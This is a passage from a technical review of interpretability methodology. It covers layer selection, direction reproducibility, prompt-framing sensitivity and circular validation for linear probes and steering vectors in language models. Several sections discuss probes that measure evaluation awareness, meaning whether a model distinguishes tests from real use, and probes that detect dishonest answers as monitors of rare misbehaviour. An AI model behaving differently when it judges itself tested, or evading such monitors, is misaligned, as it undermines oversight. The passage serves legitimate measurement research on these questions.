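| 0.25 | 0.931 | 0.309 | 0.894 | 0.125 | 0.920 | 0.229 |
| 0.31 | 0.946 | 0.455 | 0.927 | 0.246 | 0.943 | 0.364 |
| 0.375 | 0.958 | 0.427 | 0.947 | 0.368 | 0.960 | 0.460 |
| 0.44 | 0.960 | 0.333 | 0.968 | 0.561 | 0.964 | 0.589 |
| 0.50 | 0.959 | 0.194 | 0.971 | 0.381 | 0.967 | 0.668 |
| 0.63 | 0.948 | 0.065 | 0.959 | 0.047 | 0.964 | 1.041 |
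| 0.875 | 0.937 | 0.011 | 0.949 | 0.033 | 0.955 | 1.359 |

Sadeghi and Becker report that AUROC varied by at most 0.04 within each model and concept from 3/8 of the depth upward. The largest spread in their published values is 0.028. This includes a third concept, whether a model would fail to answer a question correctly in six attempts. The layer matters below 3/8 of the depth. For this third concept in Gemma, AUROC was 0.650 at the lowest depth and 0.937 at the best one.

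Steering had no such plateau. In LLaMA, the truthfulness probes at depths 0.31 and 0.63 had almost the same AUROC, 0.946 and 0.948, but the steering effect was seven times larger at 0.31. Yet steering's side effect on predictions for unrelated sentences was about 15 times larger at layer 28 than at layer 4. For sentiment in Qwen, the steering effect instead kept growing with depth.

A likely explanation is that blocks add to the hidden state without erasing it, so information remains readable after the model has finished using it, whereas a push can act only through the layers that follow. If LLaMA's middle layers use truthfulness to favour one answer over another, a later push comes too late to affect that step, but a late push towards positive sentiment can still directly raise the odds of "great" over "terrible". The sweep is consistent with this explanation but doesn't test it.

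A layer chosen for probing may be a poor place to steer the model. In Gemma, moving from depth 0.44 to depth 0.50, the layer with the best truthfulness AUROC, raises AUROC by 0.003 but reduces the steering effect by a third.

### Why the best layer is hard to identify

On a plateau, the location of the highest score is mostly chance. Suppose AUROC near its true peak at layer $\ell^*$ follows

$$R(\ell)\approx R^*-c\,(\ell-\ell^*)^2$$

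If a probe's score falls by $c$ times the squared distance from the peak layer, every layer within $\sqrt{\varepsilon/c}$ of the peak scores within $\varepsilon$ of the best. If $c$ is 0.0001 and the test can't detect differences smaller than 0.0025, the peak could be any of 11 layers. A test that could detect differences a quarter that size would still leave five candidates. If 20 layers were exactly equal, more data wouldn't identify a best one, and the measured peak would vary between samples with a standard deviation of almost six layers.

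This uncertainty doesn't matter if you only want a working probe, since any layer on the plateau will do, but it is a serious problem for claims about where a model represents something. In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) probed 11 models for whether a prompt came from a test or from ordinary use, and reported the layer with the highest AUROC in each. In Qwen 2.5, that layer was at a relative depth of 0.33 for the smallest model, 0.96 and 0.97 for the next two, 0.56 for the 7-billion-parameter model, and 0.02 and 0.03 for the two largest. The three Gemma 2 models, in order of size, peaked at 0.89, 0.98 and 0.30. Manek concluded that the information moves from late to early layers as models grow.

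Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, reanalysed the released scores by repeatedly resampling the test items and recording which layer scored best each time. The peak moved across 26% of the layers in the median case and 83% at most. Some models had the same peak layer in every resample, while others had as many as 11 different ones. Noël concludes that the peak's depth may well shift with model size, but that the peak layer is estimated too imprecisely to show it.

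This imprecision is unsurprising given the size of the test set. With 200 items per class and a true AUROC of 0.75, the standard error at any one layer is about 0.024. Neighbouring layers are tested on the same items, so their errors are similar and the layers are easier to compare, but differences of a few thousandths are still hard to detect. For the largest Gemma model, the peak AUROC was only 0.586, where chance is 0.5, so the location of the peak means little.

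If the layers are numbered as described, the very early peak in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model can't support Manek's suggestion that larger models represent the distinction as a property of the whole prompt. Manek recorded states at the input to each layer and numbered the layers from 1, so in this 48-layer model the peak's relative depth of 0.021 is the input to the first layer. There, each token's state depends only on the token itself, so averaging the scores over the prompt amounts to a weighted count of its words.

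A study that makes claims about depth should therefore show the whole curve and the distribution of the peak. Researchers can resample the test texts 1,000 times, keeping related texts together, recompute the curve each time, and report the range of layers that contains 90% of the peaks. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) summarizes a curve by the first layer to reach 60% accuracy and the share of layers that reach it. The share is usually more stable than the peak because it depends on many layers, but it changes with the threshold. In the paper's harder test, hidden-state probes must also beat a word-based classifier by at least 10 percentage points.

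### Rules for choosing a layer

*A depth fixed in advance* needs no selection data and can't be tuned to the test set. Sadeghi and Becker's chosen layer came within 0.004 of the best one in every model when they averaged over the three concepts. But a fixed depth may fall outside the plateau for another model or concept. In *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026), a study of hallucination probes on three sizes of Qwen3, the median best layer was at depths between 0.68 and 0.89, depending on the model and the token read. The paper recommends counting layers from the end instead, because those medians were all 7 to 11 layers before the last. When it groups the same results by dataset, however, the distance ranges from 3 to 15 layers, so the rule may help transfer a layer choice between model sizes but not between kinds of question.

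Choosing the layer that scores best on selection data allows for differences between models and concepts. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* takes the earliest layer with the highest cross-validated AUROC on the training texts, keeping both members of each pair in the same fold. It chooses its steering layer separately. It ranks all 32 layers by the mean difference, which is quick to compute, and checks the result with logistic regression. This check is useful because the best layer can depend on the estimator, as it did for Balp-Straffon and colleagues.

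Because exact ties are rare, choosing the earliest of the best layers seldom makes the choice more reproducible. Taking the earliest layer within one standard error of the best would do more. Comparisons between models also need an equal number of candidate layers, since a deeper model otherwise gets more chances at a high score. *Character Information in Language Models* therefore probes 12 evenly spaced layers in every model and chooses among them on separate folds. (Reporting the peak instead would have inflated its accuracies by 0.001 to 0.019.)

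The layer for a persona vector is usually the one where steering has the strongest effect. Izawa and colleagues report that Chen and colleagues (2025), who introduced these vectors, searched every fourth layer. Chen and colleagues chose layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B for most traits, layer 16 for hallucination, and layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B for all traits. Except for hallucination in Qwen, these are the first layers on such a grid at or after the sharp change in the vector's direction. Izawa and colleagues also steered the output of each attention block separately. Only the blocks where the direction changed had a large effect, except that for hallucination in Qwen it was the block one layer earlier. The cosine between neighbouring layers may therefore help narrow the search with little computation, although the evidence comes from two models of similar size.

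Later studies often use one layer for both measuring and steering a trait. In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) used layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B to do both for altruism, because its effects were "stable and interpretable". Steering at this layer raised the average gift in a game about sharing \$100 from \$15 to as much as \$55. Prompts that encouraged altruism also raised the probe score. Neither result shows whether another layer would measure altruism better. If AUROC for altruism varies as little across layers as it did for truthfulness and sentiment, layer 20 would measure it nearly as well as the best layer, but confirming this would require a layer sweep.

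Using the same layer for every concept can also distort comparisons between them. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered 50 behaviours at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B. Personality traits scored 90.8 out of 100 and impersonations of public figures scored 51.4. Bas and Novak attribute the gap to the knowledge that impersonation requires, but it could also arise because the two kinds of behaviour steer best at different layers. In Sadeghi and Becker's version of the same model, truthfulness steered best at layer 10, where steering sentiment had only about a quarter of its maximum effect.

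*Combining several layers* avoids having to choose one, but needs more labelled examples. Wu and Wei compared a probe that reads the last token at one layer with a probe that reads every token at every layer. On a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the single-layer probe has 3,584 weights and the all-layer probe has 100,352. Each probe's error starts at chance and falls towards a floor as labelled examples are added. For judging whether statements are true with an 8-billion-parameter model, their fitted curves imply that the error falls halfway to its floor after about 110 examples for the single-layer probe and 1,200 for the all-layer probe. With many examples, the all-layer probe has the lower error on Qwen2.5. The comparison doesn't show how much of this gain comes from the extra layers, because the all-layer probe also reads more tokens.

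A simpler way to combine layers is to train a separate probe on each, scale their scores to the same variance, and average them. The gain may be small, because neighbouring layers share most of their content and therefore most of their noise. If the noise in ten equally good layers has a pairwise correlation of 0.9, averaging the scores reduces the standard deviation of the noise by only 5%.

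## Does the same direction come back from new examples, prompts and code?

Even with the layer fixed, a direction depends on the examples used to extract it, the wording around them, and details of the code. Repeating the extraction with new sentences would give a somewhat different direction, and the cosine between the two measures how similar they are.

### Split-half agreement

Few researchers can afford a second dataset, so they divide the one they have. They split the examples at random into two halves, estimate a direction from each half, scale both to length 1, and take the cosine. Averaging over many random splits gives the split-half agreement:

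$$r=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\hat w(A_b)^\top\,\hat w(A'_b)$$

Here $A_b$ and $A'_b$ are the two halves in split $b$, and $B$ is the number of splits, often 100. Identical directions give 1 and perpendicular ones give 0.

Examples about the same topic have to stay in the same half. Suppose a sentiment dataset has 14 topics with four pairs each, and the four pairs about late buses share vocabulary that shifts their differences in the same way. If two of these pairs go in each half, both directions contain that shift, which raises their agreement for a reason unrelated to sentiment. Let the squared length of the true shift be 1, the variance between topics 7, and the variance between pairs within a topic 28. With seven whole topics in each half, the expected agreement is about 1/(1 + 1 + 1) = 0.33. With the same data, putting two pairs from every topic in each half raises it to 1.5/2.5 = 0.60.

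Agreement grows with the number of examples in a predictable way. Let each pair difference be a constant shift $\delta$ plus noise with total variance $\mathrm{tr}(S)$, as in the comparison of PCA variants. The average of $n$ differences has a squared length of about $\|\delta\|^2+\mathrm{tr}(S)/n$, while the product of two independent averages is about $\|\delta\|^2$, so

$$r\approx\frac{n}{n+\kappa},\qquad \kappa=\frac{\mathrm{tr}(S)}{\|\delta\|^2}$$

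The constant $\kappa$ is the number of pairs per half at which agreement reaches 0.5. Doubling $n$ turns $r$ into $2r/(1+r)$, the Spearman–Brown formula. Directions from the full dataset are therefore more reproducible than directions from each half. For example, a split-half $r$ of 0.74 becomes 0.85 for the full dataset.

### Probes that predict from unstable directions

In *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*, Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026) measured split-half agreement for sentiment in English, Hausa and Yoruba. Native speakers wrote 100 pairs of messages per language, four on each of 25 topics. Each pair had one pleased and one annoyed message about the same topic. The researchers used ten topics to choose the layer with the highest agreement, then measured the final agreement on the other fifteen, split into halves of seven and eight.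 They also trained a logistic probe on the first ten topics and tested it on the other fifteen at the same layer. The table gives split-half agreement at the last token, with the probe's accuracy in brackets.

| Model | English | Hausa | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | 0.852 (0.983) | 0.703 (0.767) | 0.101 (0.625) |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.870 (1.000) | 0.762 (0.808) | 0.399 (0.683) |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.804 (0.992) | 0.598 (0.808) | 0.185 (0.625) |
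| AfroLlama | 0.737 (0.967) | 0.589 (0.867) | 0.329 (0.742) |

Directions extracted from two halves of the data agree well in English (0.737 to 0.870), less well in Hausa (0.589 to 0.762) and poorly in Yoruba (0.101 to 0.399). Every probe still beats the chance accuracy of 0.5. For Gemma 4 E2B on Yoruba, the 95% interval for agreement is −0.10 to 0.30, so the two directions may be unrelated, but the interval for accuracy is 0.54 to 0.72, entirely above chance.

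Accuracy in Yoruba is also low, which weakens the contrast. The agreement figure is also for the mean difference, while the accuracy figure is for logistic regression. Comparing the logistic probes' own weights shows a stronger contrast. With averaged tokens, the E2B probe for English was 94% accurate, but the weights of two such probes, trained on separate halves of the evaluation topics, had an average cosine of only 0.18. Logistic weights agreed less than mean differences in all 23 comparisons, though Said and colleagues had chosen the layers to maximize the agreement of mean differences.

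Two nearly perpendicular directions can both predict the class because the space has so many dimensions. In a hypothetical model, each state has 4,096 independent numbers with a variance of 1, and the class averages lie 4 apart along one line. A mean difference from 57 examples per class contains that gap plus sampling noise with a length of about 12, spread across the other dimensions. Its cosine with the true direction is only 0.32, but it still reaches an AUROC of 0.81 on new examples. A second sample of the same size gives a direction with the same gap but independent noise, and its cosine with the first is 0.10.

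Said and colleagues suggest another possible reason, that different topics contain different cues to sentiment, but did not test it. They also don't claim to know why the languages differ. Tokenizers split a Yoruba word into 2.6 to 2.9 tokens on average and an English word into 1.1, but the amount of training text also differs between languages. Three writers per language each covered their own topics, so the halves differ in writer as well as topic. Dividing the topics in twenty different ways left the order of the languages unchanged in all 77 complete last-token comparisons. This suggests that the order doesn't depend on which topics go in which half, but every division used the same 25 topics.

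Averaging over tokens made the directions less reproducible in English and Hausa. For E2B, agreement fell from 0.852 to 0.723 in English and from 0.703 to 0.424 in Hausa. The drop was statistically clear in all four models for English and in two for Hausa. Results for Yoruba were mixed. Each pooling rule had its own best layer, so some of the difference comes from the layer.

### A stable direction for text length

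High agreement can be just as misleading as high accuracy. With averaged tokens, the most reproducible Yoruba "sentiment" direction in AfroLlama came from layer 2, with an agreement of 0.943 on the topics used to choose layers. Said and colleagues compared it with a length direction, which they computed by averaging the two messages in each pair and subtracting the short pairs from the long ones. The absolute cosine between the two directions was 0.997.

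New examples would still produce this direction as long as pleased and annoyed messages differed in length. The average included special tokens, so a very large first-token state could explain the result, but the study didn't check this. Instead, it excluded every layer where the overlap with length was 0.15 or more, which left no usable layer for AfroLlama on Yoruba in the main topic split.

A probe can therefore predict the label even if its direction changes from sample to sample. Even when the direction is reproducible, it can represent something other than the label.

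Split-half agreement is also necessary for interpreting a cosine between directions from two datasets. Noise lowers that cosine even if both datasets have the same underlying direction. If their split-half agreements are $r_A$ and $r_X$ and their errors are independent, the expected cosine is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2r_A}{1+r_A}\cdot\frac{2r_X}{1+r_X}}$$

For E2B, directions from native Yoruba texts and from human translations had a cosine of 0.058. The formula gives only 0.082 for identical underlying directions, so these data can't be used to distinguish identical directions from unrelated ones. Native and machine-translated Hausa had a cosine of 0.524, but the formula gives 0.772, and the 95% interval for the shortfall excludes zero. The Hausa result is therefore better evidence of a real difference, even though its cosine is higher. The formula fails when the errors are not independent. For native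 texts translated into English and back, the cosine exceeded the formula's value in all fifteen comparisons, presumably because the translations retain quirks of the original sentences.

### What "reliable with a handful" means

*Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2025) uses "reliable" to mean good detection on held-out text, so its title does not directly contradict these results. Tyagi and Heimersheim want to detect rare misbehaviour in AI systems, for which researchers might have three confirmed cases and thousands of harmless ones. They trained probes for spam on Gemma-2-9B and for dishonest answers on Llama-3.3-70B, using between 1 and 150 positive examples and shuffling the data with ten random seeds. They measured detection by AUROC and by the share of positives caught at a 1% false-positive rate.

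With 1 to 10 positive examples, adding 1,750 negatives for spam raised the average AUROC of the five best probes by 0.045 over training with equal numbers of positives and negatives, and adding 340 for dishonesty raised it by 0.055. The gain almost disappeared with 50 to 150 positives. When spam probes trained on emails with 1 to 10 positives were tested on text messages, the added negatives raised AUROC by 0.012 but lowered the share of positives caught by 0.031.

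They never compared the directions of two probes, so their findings don't conflict with those of Said and colleagues. In the invented 4,096-number model, keeping five positives but increasing the negatives from five to 1,750 raises the AUROC from 0.61 to 0.65, while the expected cosine between directions from two separate samples rises only from 0.01 to 0.02. The extra negatives remove noise from the negative average but not from the positive one.

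Both properties appear together in Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*. They had language models write 1,000 pairs of stories for each of 1,036 contrasts, such as honesty and deception, and computed mean differences in models with 8 to 9 billion parameters. These are the ranges of the medians across models:

| Stories per side | AUROC on held-out stories | Agreement of independent directions |
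|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.81–0.93 | 0.39–0.47 |
| 128 | 0.985–0.997 | 0.91–0.93 |

Eight stories are enough for a fair detector but far too few for a stable direction. Agreement between directions increases with the number of stories $n$ as $n/(n+\kappa)$ predicts. Agreement of 0.39 to 0.47 at eight stories implies a $\kappa$ of 9 to 12.5, which gives 0.91 to 0.93 at 128 stories. Directions from halves of the full set, with 500 stories each, agreed at 0.994 to 0.995, above the predicted 0.98.

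The number of examples needed depends on the concept and on what the resulting direction is compared with. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) reports that, for most of 36 behaviours, a direction from about 150 pairs had a cosine above 0.95 with a reference direction from 500 pairs. The 150 pairs were among the 500, so the two directions shared some noise. Under the same noise model, a cosine of 0.95 with the reference corresponds to about 0.86 between directions from two independent sets of 150 pairs.

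### Thirty-six ways to announce a test

Collecting more examples only tests whether a direction stays the same when the examples change. Noël kept the examples fixed and changed the prompt around them. He studied evaluation awareness, the extent to which a model distinguishes a test from ordinary use. Researchers usually measure it with the mean difference in activations between prompts that present a task as a test and prompts that present it as real use. The method doesn't specify how to word either prompt.

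Noël wrote six evaluation framings, including a benchmark, a red-team exercise and a trial under human oversight, and six deployment framings, such as a private chat or a request to a company's software. Combining them gives 36 pairs, and he put exactly the same task text inside each one. Two directions from the same pair of framings, estimated on separate halves of the tasks, had an average cosine of 0.9995. Directions from different pairs had an average cosine of 0.375, an angle of 68 degrees. (With last-token pooling the figures were 0.984 and 0.352, so the result does not come from averaging over the framing's own words.)

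We learn little about the concept from the near-perfect agreement across tasks. Split-half agreement can only detect instability caused by something that differs between the halves, and every task uses the same two framings, so each one measures the same difference in wording. The direction from a single task already had a cosine of 0.9925 with the full direction. When Noël repeated the check on Manek's released examples, whose wording varies, the direction from one example had a cosine of only 0.138.

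He then scored the directions on 400 prompts, which their source had labelled as tests or real requests, in four sizes of Qwen2.5. The score was the largest distance of AUROC from 0.5 at any layer. These three rows share one evaluation framing, the oversight trial, and differ only in the deployment framing:

| Deployment framing | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with log model size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
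| An agent partway through a user's job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| A model behind an app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| A private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

Across all 36 pairs, the correlation ranged from −0.988 to +0.939, with 21 positive and 15 negative. Chaudhary and colleagues reported in 2025 that evaluation awareness increases with model size, and Manek found the opposite trend. Both their correlations fall within this range.

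The range of correlations is weak evidence on its own, because correlations across only four points are often extreme. If the four scores were random and normally distributed, every correlation between −1 and +1 would be equally likely, and 36 draws would cover nearly the whole range. Noël therefore recomputed each slope on separate halves of the 400 prompts. The two sets of slopes correlated at 0.776, or 0.874 after correcting for the smaller halves, so the choice of scoring prompts doesn't explain the slopes. They could still reflect quirks of these four models rather than a trend that would continue in larger ones. Across six sizes of Qwen3, the correlations ranged from −0.622 to +0.999, and two thirds were positive.

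A direction can stay nearly the same when the prompt changes. Scherbakov and colleagues presented their stories in five formats, from plain text to a chat with a request for a story, and the directions had average cosines between 0.92 and 0.97 in Qwen3-8B. The added text was the same on both sides of each contrast, so subtraction removed most of its effect, and they averaged only over the story's tokens. In Noël's design, the added text is the contrast itself, so subtraction does not remove its effect.

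Braun compared seven prompt types, some of which also used different instructions for the two sides of the contrast. Cosine similarities between the resulting directions ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, yet on average the directions changed the model's answers by about the same amount. Some of the difference between directions comes from the token at which the activations are read. Some prompts stop just before the model chooses an answer, while others include the answer and so capture the state after the choice.

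### Why more prompts help and more items do not

Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues introduced in the 1960s, is a way to find out which kind of repetition makes a measurement more reliable. It first separates the object of measurement from the facets, which are the conditions that could have been different. *On the Dependability and Feasibility of Layperson Ratings of Divergent Thinking*, for example, treats the person as the object and the raters, task families and individual items as facets. For evaluation awareness, the object is the language model, and the facets are the prompt framing and the scoring items.

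A score is then the sum of a part for the model $m$, a part for the prompt $w$, a part for the items $i$, and interactions, which are effects of particular combinations. A prompt that lowers every model's score by 0.05 has a main effect and does not change the ranking of the models. There is a model-by-prompt interaction if, for example, model A scores 0.20 with one prompt and 0.10 with another, while model B scores 0.10 and 0.20. The models are then equal on average, and their ranking depends entirely on the prompt.

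Crossing all the models, prompts and items makes it possible to estimate the variance of each part. The reliability of a ranking based on $k$ prompts and $n$ blocks of items is

$$E\rho^2(k,n)=\frac{\sigma_m^2}{\sigma_m^2+\dfrac{\sigma_{mw}^2}{k}+\dfrac{\sigma_{mi}^2}{n}+\dfrac{\sigma_{\mathrm{res}}^2}{kn}}$$

where $\sigma_m^2$ is the variance between models, $\sigma_{mw}^2$ and $\sigma_{mi}^2$ are the variances of the model-by-prompt and model-by-item interactions, and $\sigma_{\mathrm{res}}^2$ is what remains. A value of 1 means that other prompts and items would rank the models the same way. Main effects of prompts and items are missing from the formula because they shift all models equally.

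Adding items reduces only the terms divided by $n$, the number of items. It doesn't reduce the model-by-prompt term, because every new item repeats the same prompt's bias towards certain models. In Noël's main design, this term was 13.4 times the model-by-item term. The usual procedure, with one prompt and one sample of items, had a reliability of 0.018. Unlimited items would raise it only to 0.021, whereas unlimited prompts would raise it to 0.541. The limit of 0.021 implies that the model-by-prompt variance is about 47 times the variance between models, since 1/(1 + 47) ≈ 0.021.

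Researchers often ask for a reliability of 0.80, which these four models could not reach with any number of prompts. About nine prompts would be enough if models really differed as much as the published scores suggest. Noël measured the differences between four OLMo-2 models instead of assuming them, and found that ten prompts were needed.

These figures are rough because the main design estimates the variance between models from only four models, all from one family. Noël also found a larger interaction with prompts than with items in Qwen3 and OLMo-2, but the reliability with one prompt ranged from 0.012 to 0.263 between families, so the exact values do not apply across families. Most of the results also concern a single concept.

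*Beyond classical metrics* explains that a measurement is reliable only relative to the conditions over which a researcher wants to generalize. A red-team exercise and a public leaderboard are both tests, but a model could reasonably represent them differently. A researcher who cares only about human oversight would need many wordings of an oversight prompt, and this experiment has only one wording per framing. The low cosines between framings may therefore reflect both instability in measuring one concept and real differences between related concepts.

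### Choices that never reach the paper

Two researchers using the same examples and prompts can get different scores because their code differs. Noël wrote 12 versions of one published procedure, all consistent with its description. They differed in which layers could supply the maximum, whether they dropped the start token and blank tokens before averaging, whether they shortened long prompts, and how the prompt file marked the end of a line. Implementation accounted for 27.5% of the total variance in the score, more than any other component. Reliability was 0.526 with the implementation fixed, but 0.041 when generalizing over implementations as well.

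The 27.5% depends on which versions Noël chose to include, but small details did change conclusions. At one point in his own project, a file conversion between Windows and Unix line endings changed how the prompts split into tokens, and this alone reversed the sign of a main result. He also found two score files in the published studies' released data with the layer and item axes swapped. The published figure could be reproduced from the files as stored but not after correcting the axes, and the sign of the reported trend with model size depended on which version was right.

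Such errors raise no warning. Yen (2026), in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, trained a probe to detect when a model replaces a statement in a text with its own belief. For Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, the probe's AUROC was 0.534 (95% interval 0.48 to 0.59), which would normally suggest that the model has no direction for this. But the program had added the start token twice, once when it formatted each prompt as a chat and again when it tokenized the result.

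Removing the duplicate token changed the selected layer and the AUROC. It also changed the number of positive examples from 76 to 82, so the extra token probably affected the model's own output as well as the probe. Yen declined to interpret the corrected score because he had not measured how well random directions would do on Mistral. The original chance-level result was unreliable, but the corrected score does not establish that a working probe exists. Printing the token list of one formatted prompt would have revealed the duplicate before any training.

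## How does the validation of a probe become circular?

Validation is circular when researchers test a probe on evidence that already shaped the probe, its settings or its labels. This can make the test score too high even when the code is correct and the direction is reproducible. Neuroscientists argued publicly about this mistake in 2009, and their dispute helps separate two questions that are easy to confuse, whether an effect exists and how large it is.

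### The 2009 dispute about brain scans

A brain scanner measures activity in 40,000 to 500,000 small cubes called voxels. By 2009, several prominent papers had reported correlations above 0.8 between people's emotions or personality and the activity in some part of the brain. One of them found a correlation of 0.88, in 13 people, between distress at being rejected and activity in one region. Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009), in *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, argued that such values were implausible, because noise in two measurements limits how strongly they can correlate:

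$$r_{\text{observed}}=r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\text{reliability}_A\times\text{reliability}_B}$$

A measurement's reliability is how strongly it correlates with a repeat of itself. With reliabilities of 0.8 for personality scales and 0.7 for voxels, even a perfect relationship between the two would give an observed correlation of only about 0.75.

Vul and colleagues surveyed the researchers behind 55 articles, and 53 replied. In 28 cases, the researchers had correlated activity in every voxel with a measure of personality or emotion, selected the voxels with high correlations, and reported those correlations from the same data. Each measured correlation is the true value plus noise, so the voxels that pass a high threshold tend to be those where noise raised the correlation.

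In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009) call the use of the same data for selection and analysis "double dipping". They applied widely used methods to pure noise and obtained spurious effects, including with pattern analysis, which reads information from many voxels at once, much as a probe does from many activation values. According to Begley, in *Brain Imaging and (More) Voodoo, But Politer*, they found double dipping in 57 of the 134 brain-imaging papers that five leading journals had published in a year.

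A simulation on the website of the MRC CBU, a brain research unit in Cambridge, shows that selecting a region can distort even a comparison that the selection was not based on. The simulation selects a region that responds more to condition A than to condition D, then compares A with B, which have the same true effect. The difference between A and B is significant (p < 0.01) because the selection favoured voxels where noise had raised the response to A, but not those where noise had raised the response to B. Selecting the region with separate data removes this false difference.

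The replies disputed how much this mattered. *Correlations in Social Neuroscience Aren't Voodoo* (2009) defended searching the whole brain as a valid single-step way to identify regions with reliable correlations. It accepted that estimates made after a search are biased, but only by about 0.12. Nichols and Poline (2009), in *Commentary on Vul et al.'s (2009) “Puzzlingly High Correlations”*, called the criticism overstated and said that neuroimagers already knew they had to account for multiple testing. Yarkoni (2009), in *Big Correlations in Little Studies*, agreed that the correlations were grossly inflated, but blamed small samples combined with strict significance thresholds.

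With 20 people and a threshold of p < 0.001, a correlation has to exceed 0.68 to be significant. If the true correlation is 0.4, every study that detects it will report a value at least 0.28 too high. Yarkoni's explanation is compatible with that of Vul and colleagues, because selecting by the measured value creates the bias and a small sample makes it large. A properly corrected significance test can show that a correlation exists, but estimating its size requires new data.

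### Fitted examples and their near-copies

In probing, researchers choose among layers, pooling rules and estimators rather than voxels. But a score can be circular even before this choice, if the test includes examples used to compute the direction.

A trained classifier with more weights than examples can fit random labels perfectly. The mean difference involves no training, so it may seem safe, but it has the same problem. Take 50 positive and 50 negative states, each with 4,096 independent numbers of variance 1, and no difference at all between the classes. The mean difference is then pure sampling noise. Because each state contributed a fiftieth of its own class's average, its score is shifted towards its own class. The gap between the class averages, in standard deviations, is

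$$d'\approx\sqrt{\frac{2d}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{2\times4096}{50}}=12.8$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions and $n$ the number of examples per class. The AUROC on these 100 examples is 1, while on new examples it is 0.5.

A test text doesn't have to be in the training data for this to happen, since a near-copy has a similar effect. Suppose the texts come in contrastive pairs. Each pair's topic shifts both of its states by $c$ from the overall average, and the concept separates the two by $\delta$. A random split often puts one member in the training data and the other in the test data. The training member then adds its topic to the mean difference with the wrong sign for its partner. If this happens to every test text, the expected gap between the class averages of the test scores is about

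$$\|\delta\|^2-\frac{2\|c\|^2}{n}$$

With 400 training texts per class and a topic shift 20 times as long as the concept shift, the second term is twice the first. The probe then ranks the test classes in the wrong order, even though the concept is present. If the near-copies share a label instead, as paraphrases of one statement do, the second term is added rather than subtracted, and the leakage raises the score.

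Yen found the first kind of leakage in his own code. He trained a probe on paired examples, one where a passage contradicts the model's stored knowledge and one where it does not. Held-out accuracy at layer 8 was 0.244 when he split the rows at random and 0.56 when he kept both versions of each example on the same side of the split. A score of 0.244 is an obvious warning because chance on a balanced two-way task is 0.5, but leakage between near-copies with the same label is harder to notice because it raises accuracy and makes the probe look good.

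Repeated texts don't always affect scores much. The 400 prompts on which Noël scored his directions contained only five repeats, and keeping repeats in the same fold changed the AUROC of a word-based classifier from 0.994 to 0.993.

### How much the best of many scores is inflated

Suppose the split is clean, but the researcher tries all 32 layers on the test data and reports the best. For a probe without any signal, the standard error of AUROC is

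$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{n_1+n_0+1}{12\,n_1n_0}}$$

where $n_1$ and $n_0$ are the numbers of positive and negative test examples. With 50 of each it is 0.058. The highest of 32 independent normal values lies on average 2.07 standard deviations above the mean, so the best layer averages 0.5 + 2.07 × 0.058 = 0.62. Additional choices raise this further. The table assumes that all the options are independent and worthless:

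| What the researcher tries on the test data | Average best AUROC, 50 texts per class | Average best AUROC, 500 texts per class |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed probe | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 32 layers | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| 32 layers, each with either sign | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| 32 layers, 5 pooling rules and 3 estimators | 0.68 | 0.56 |

Errors in real layers are not independent, because neighbouring layers share most of their noise. If the errors of any two layers have correlation $\rho$, the average inflation is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. At $\rho = 0.9$, the best of 32 layers averages 0.54, compared with 0.62 if the errors were independent.

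However, the shared part of the error still moves all layers up or down together. In this example, 5% of searches would give a best AUROC above about 0.63, while a single fixed layer would exceed 0.595 equally often. Noël estimated that searching the layers of each of 15 models in a 2025 study by Chaudhary and colleagues was equivalent to searching between 4 and 44.5 independent layers. In the median model, this selection effect accounted for 30% of the reported score. The effect was similar for small and large models, so subtracting it only reduced the correlation between score and model size from 0.600 to 0.561.

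Choosing texts after seeing their scores has a similar effect. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes researchers who find no overall change in a group of neurons, then split the neurons by their baseline activity. This split makes the neurons that started low appear to increase. In probing, a researcher might take the 100 texts that a last-token probe classified worst and find that mean pooling does better on them. Those texts were the worst partly by chance, so almost any other reasonable probe would do better on them.

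### Repeating the whole search with shuffled labels

The number of effectively independent layers is hard to work out, but researchers can measure the inflation directly with a permutation test:

1. Shuffle the labels. If the texts come in pairs, swap labels only within pairs, so that the shuffled data keep the same structure.
2. Repeat the entire procedure: estimate a direction at every layer, try every pooling rule, fix the signs and choose a winner in the same way as before.
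3. Record the winner's score.
4. Do this $K$ times, and count the number $b$ of shuffles whose winner scores at least as high as the real probe.

The average of the winners' scores is the chance floor. The p-value is $(1+b)/(K+1)$.

A common shortcut is to shuffle the labels only at the selected layer. This leaves out the search over layers, so the chance baseline is an AUROC of 0.5. In the example with 32 independent layers, an AUROC of 0.62 would get a p-value of about 0.02, even though the search produces 0.62 on average when there is no signal.

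The number of shuffles also limits how small the p-value can be. With 100 shuffles, the minimum is about 0.01. Yen tested 21 layers separately and adjusted for the number of tests, which multiplies the smallest p-value by 21. His 100 shuffled-label probes could not have given a significant result, however good the real probe was, and he would have needed at least 419.

### Why a meaningless direction can score well

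Shuffling every label shows whether the search alone could have produced the score. But if the two test classes differ in many ways, a direction unrelated to the concept may also separate them. Researchers can measure how well such a direction separates the classes by keeping the real test labels and replacing the probe's direction with a random one or one computed from shuffled training labels.

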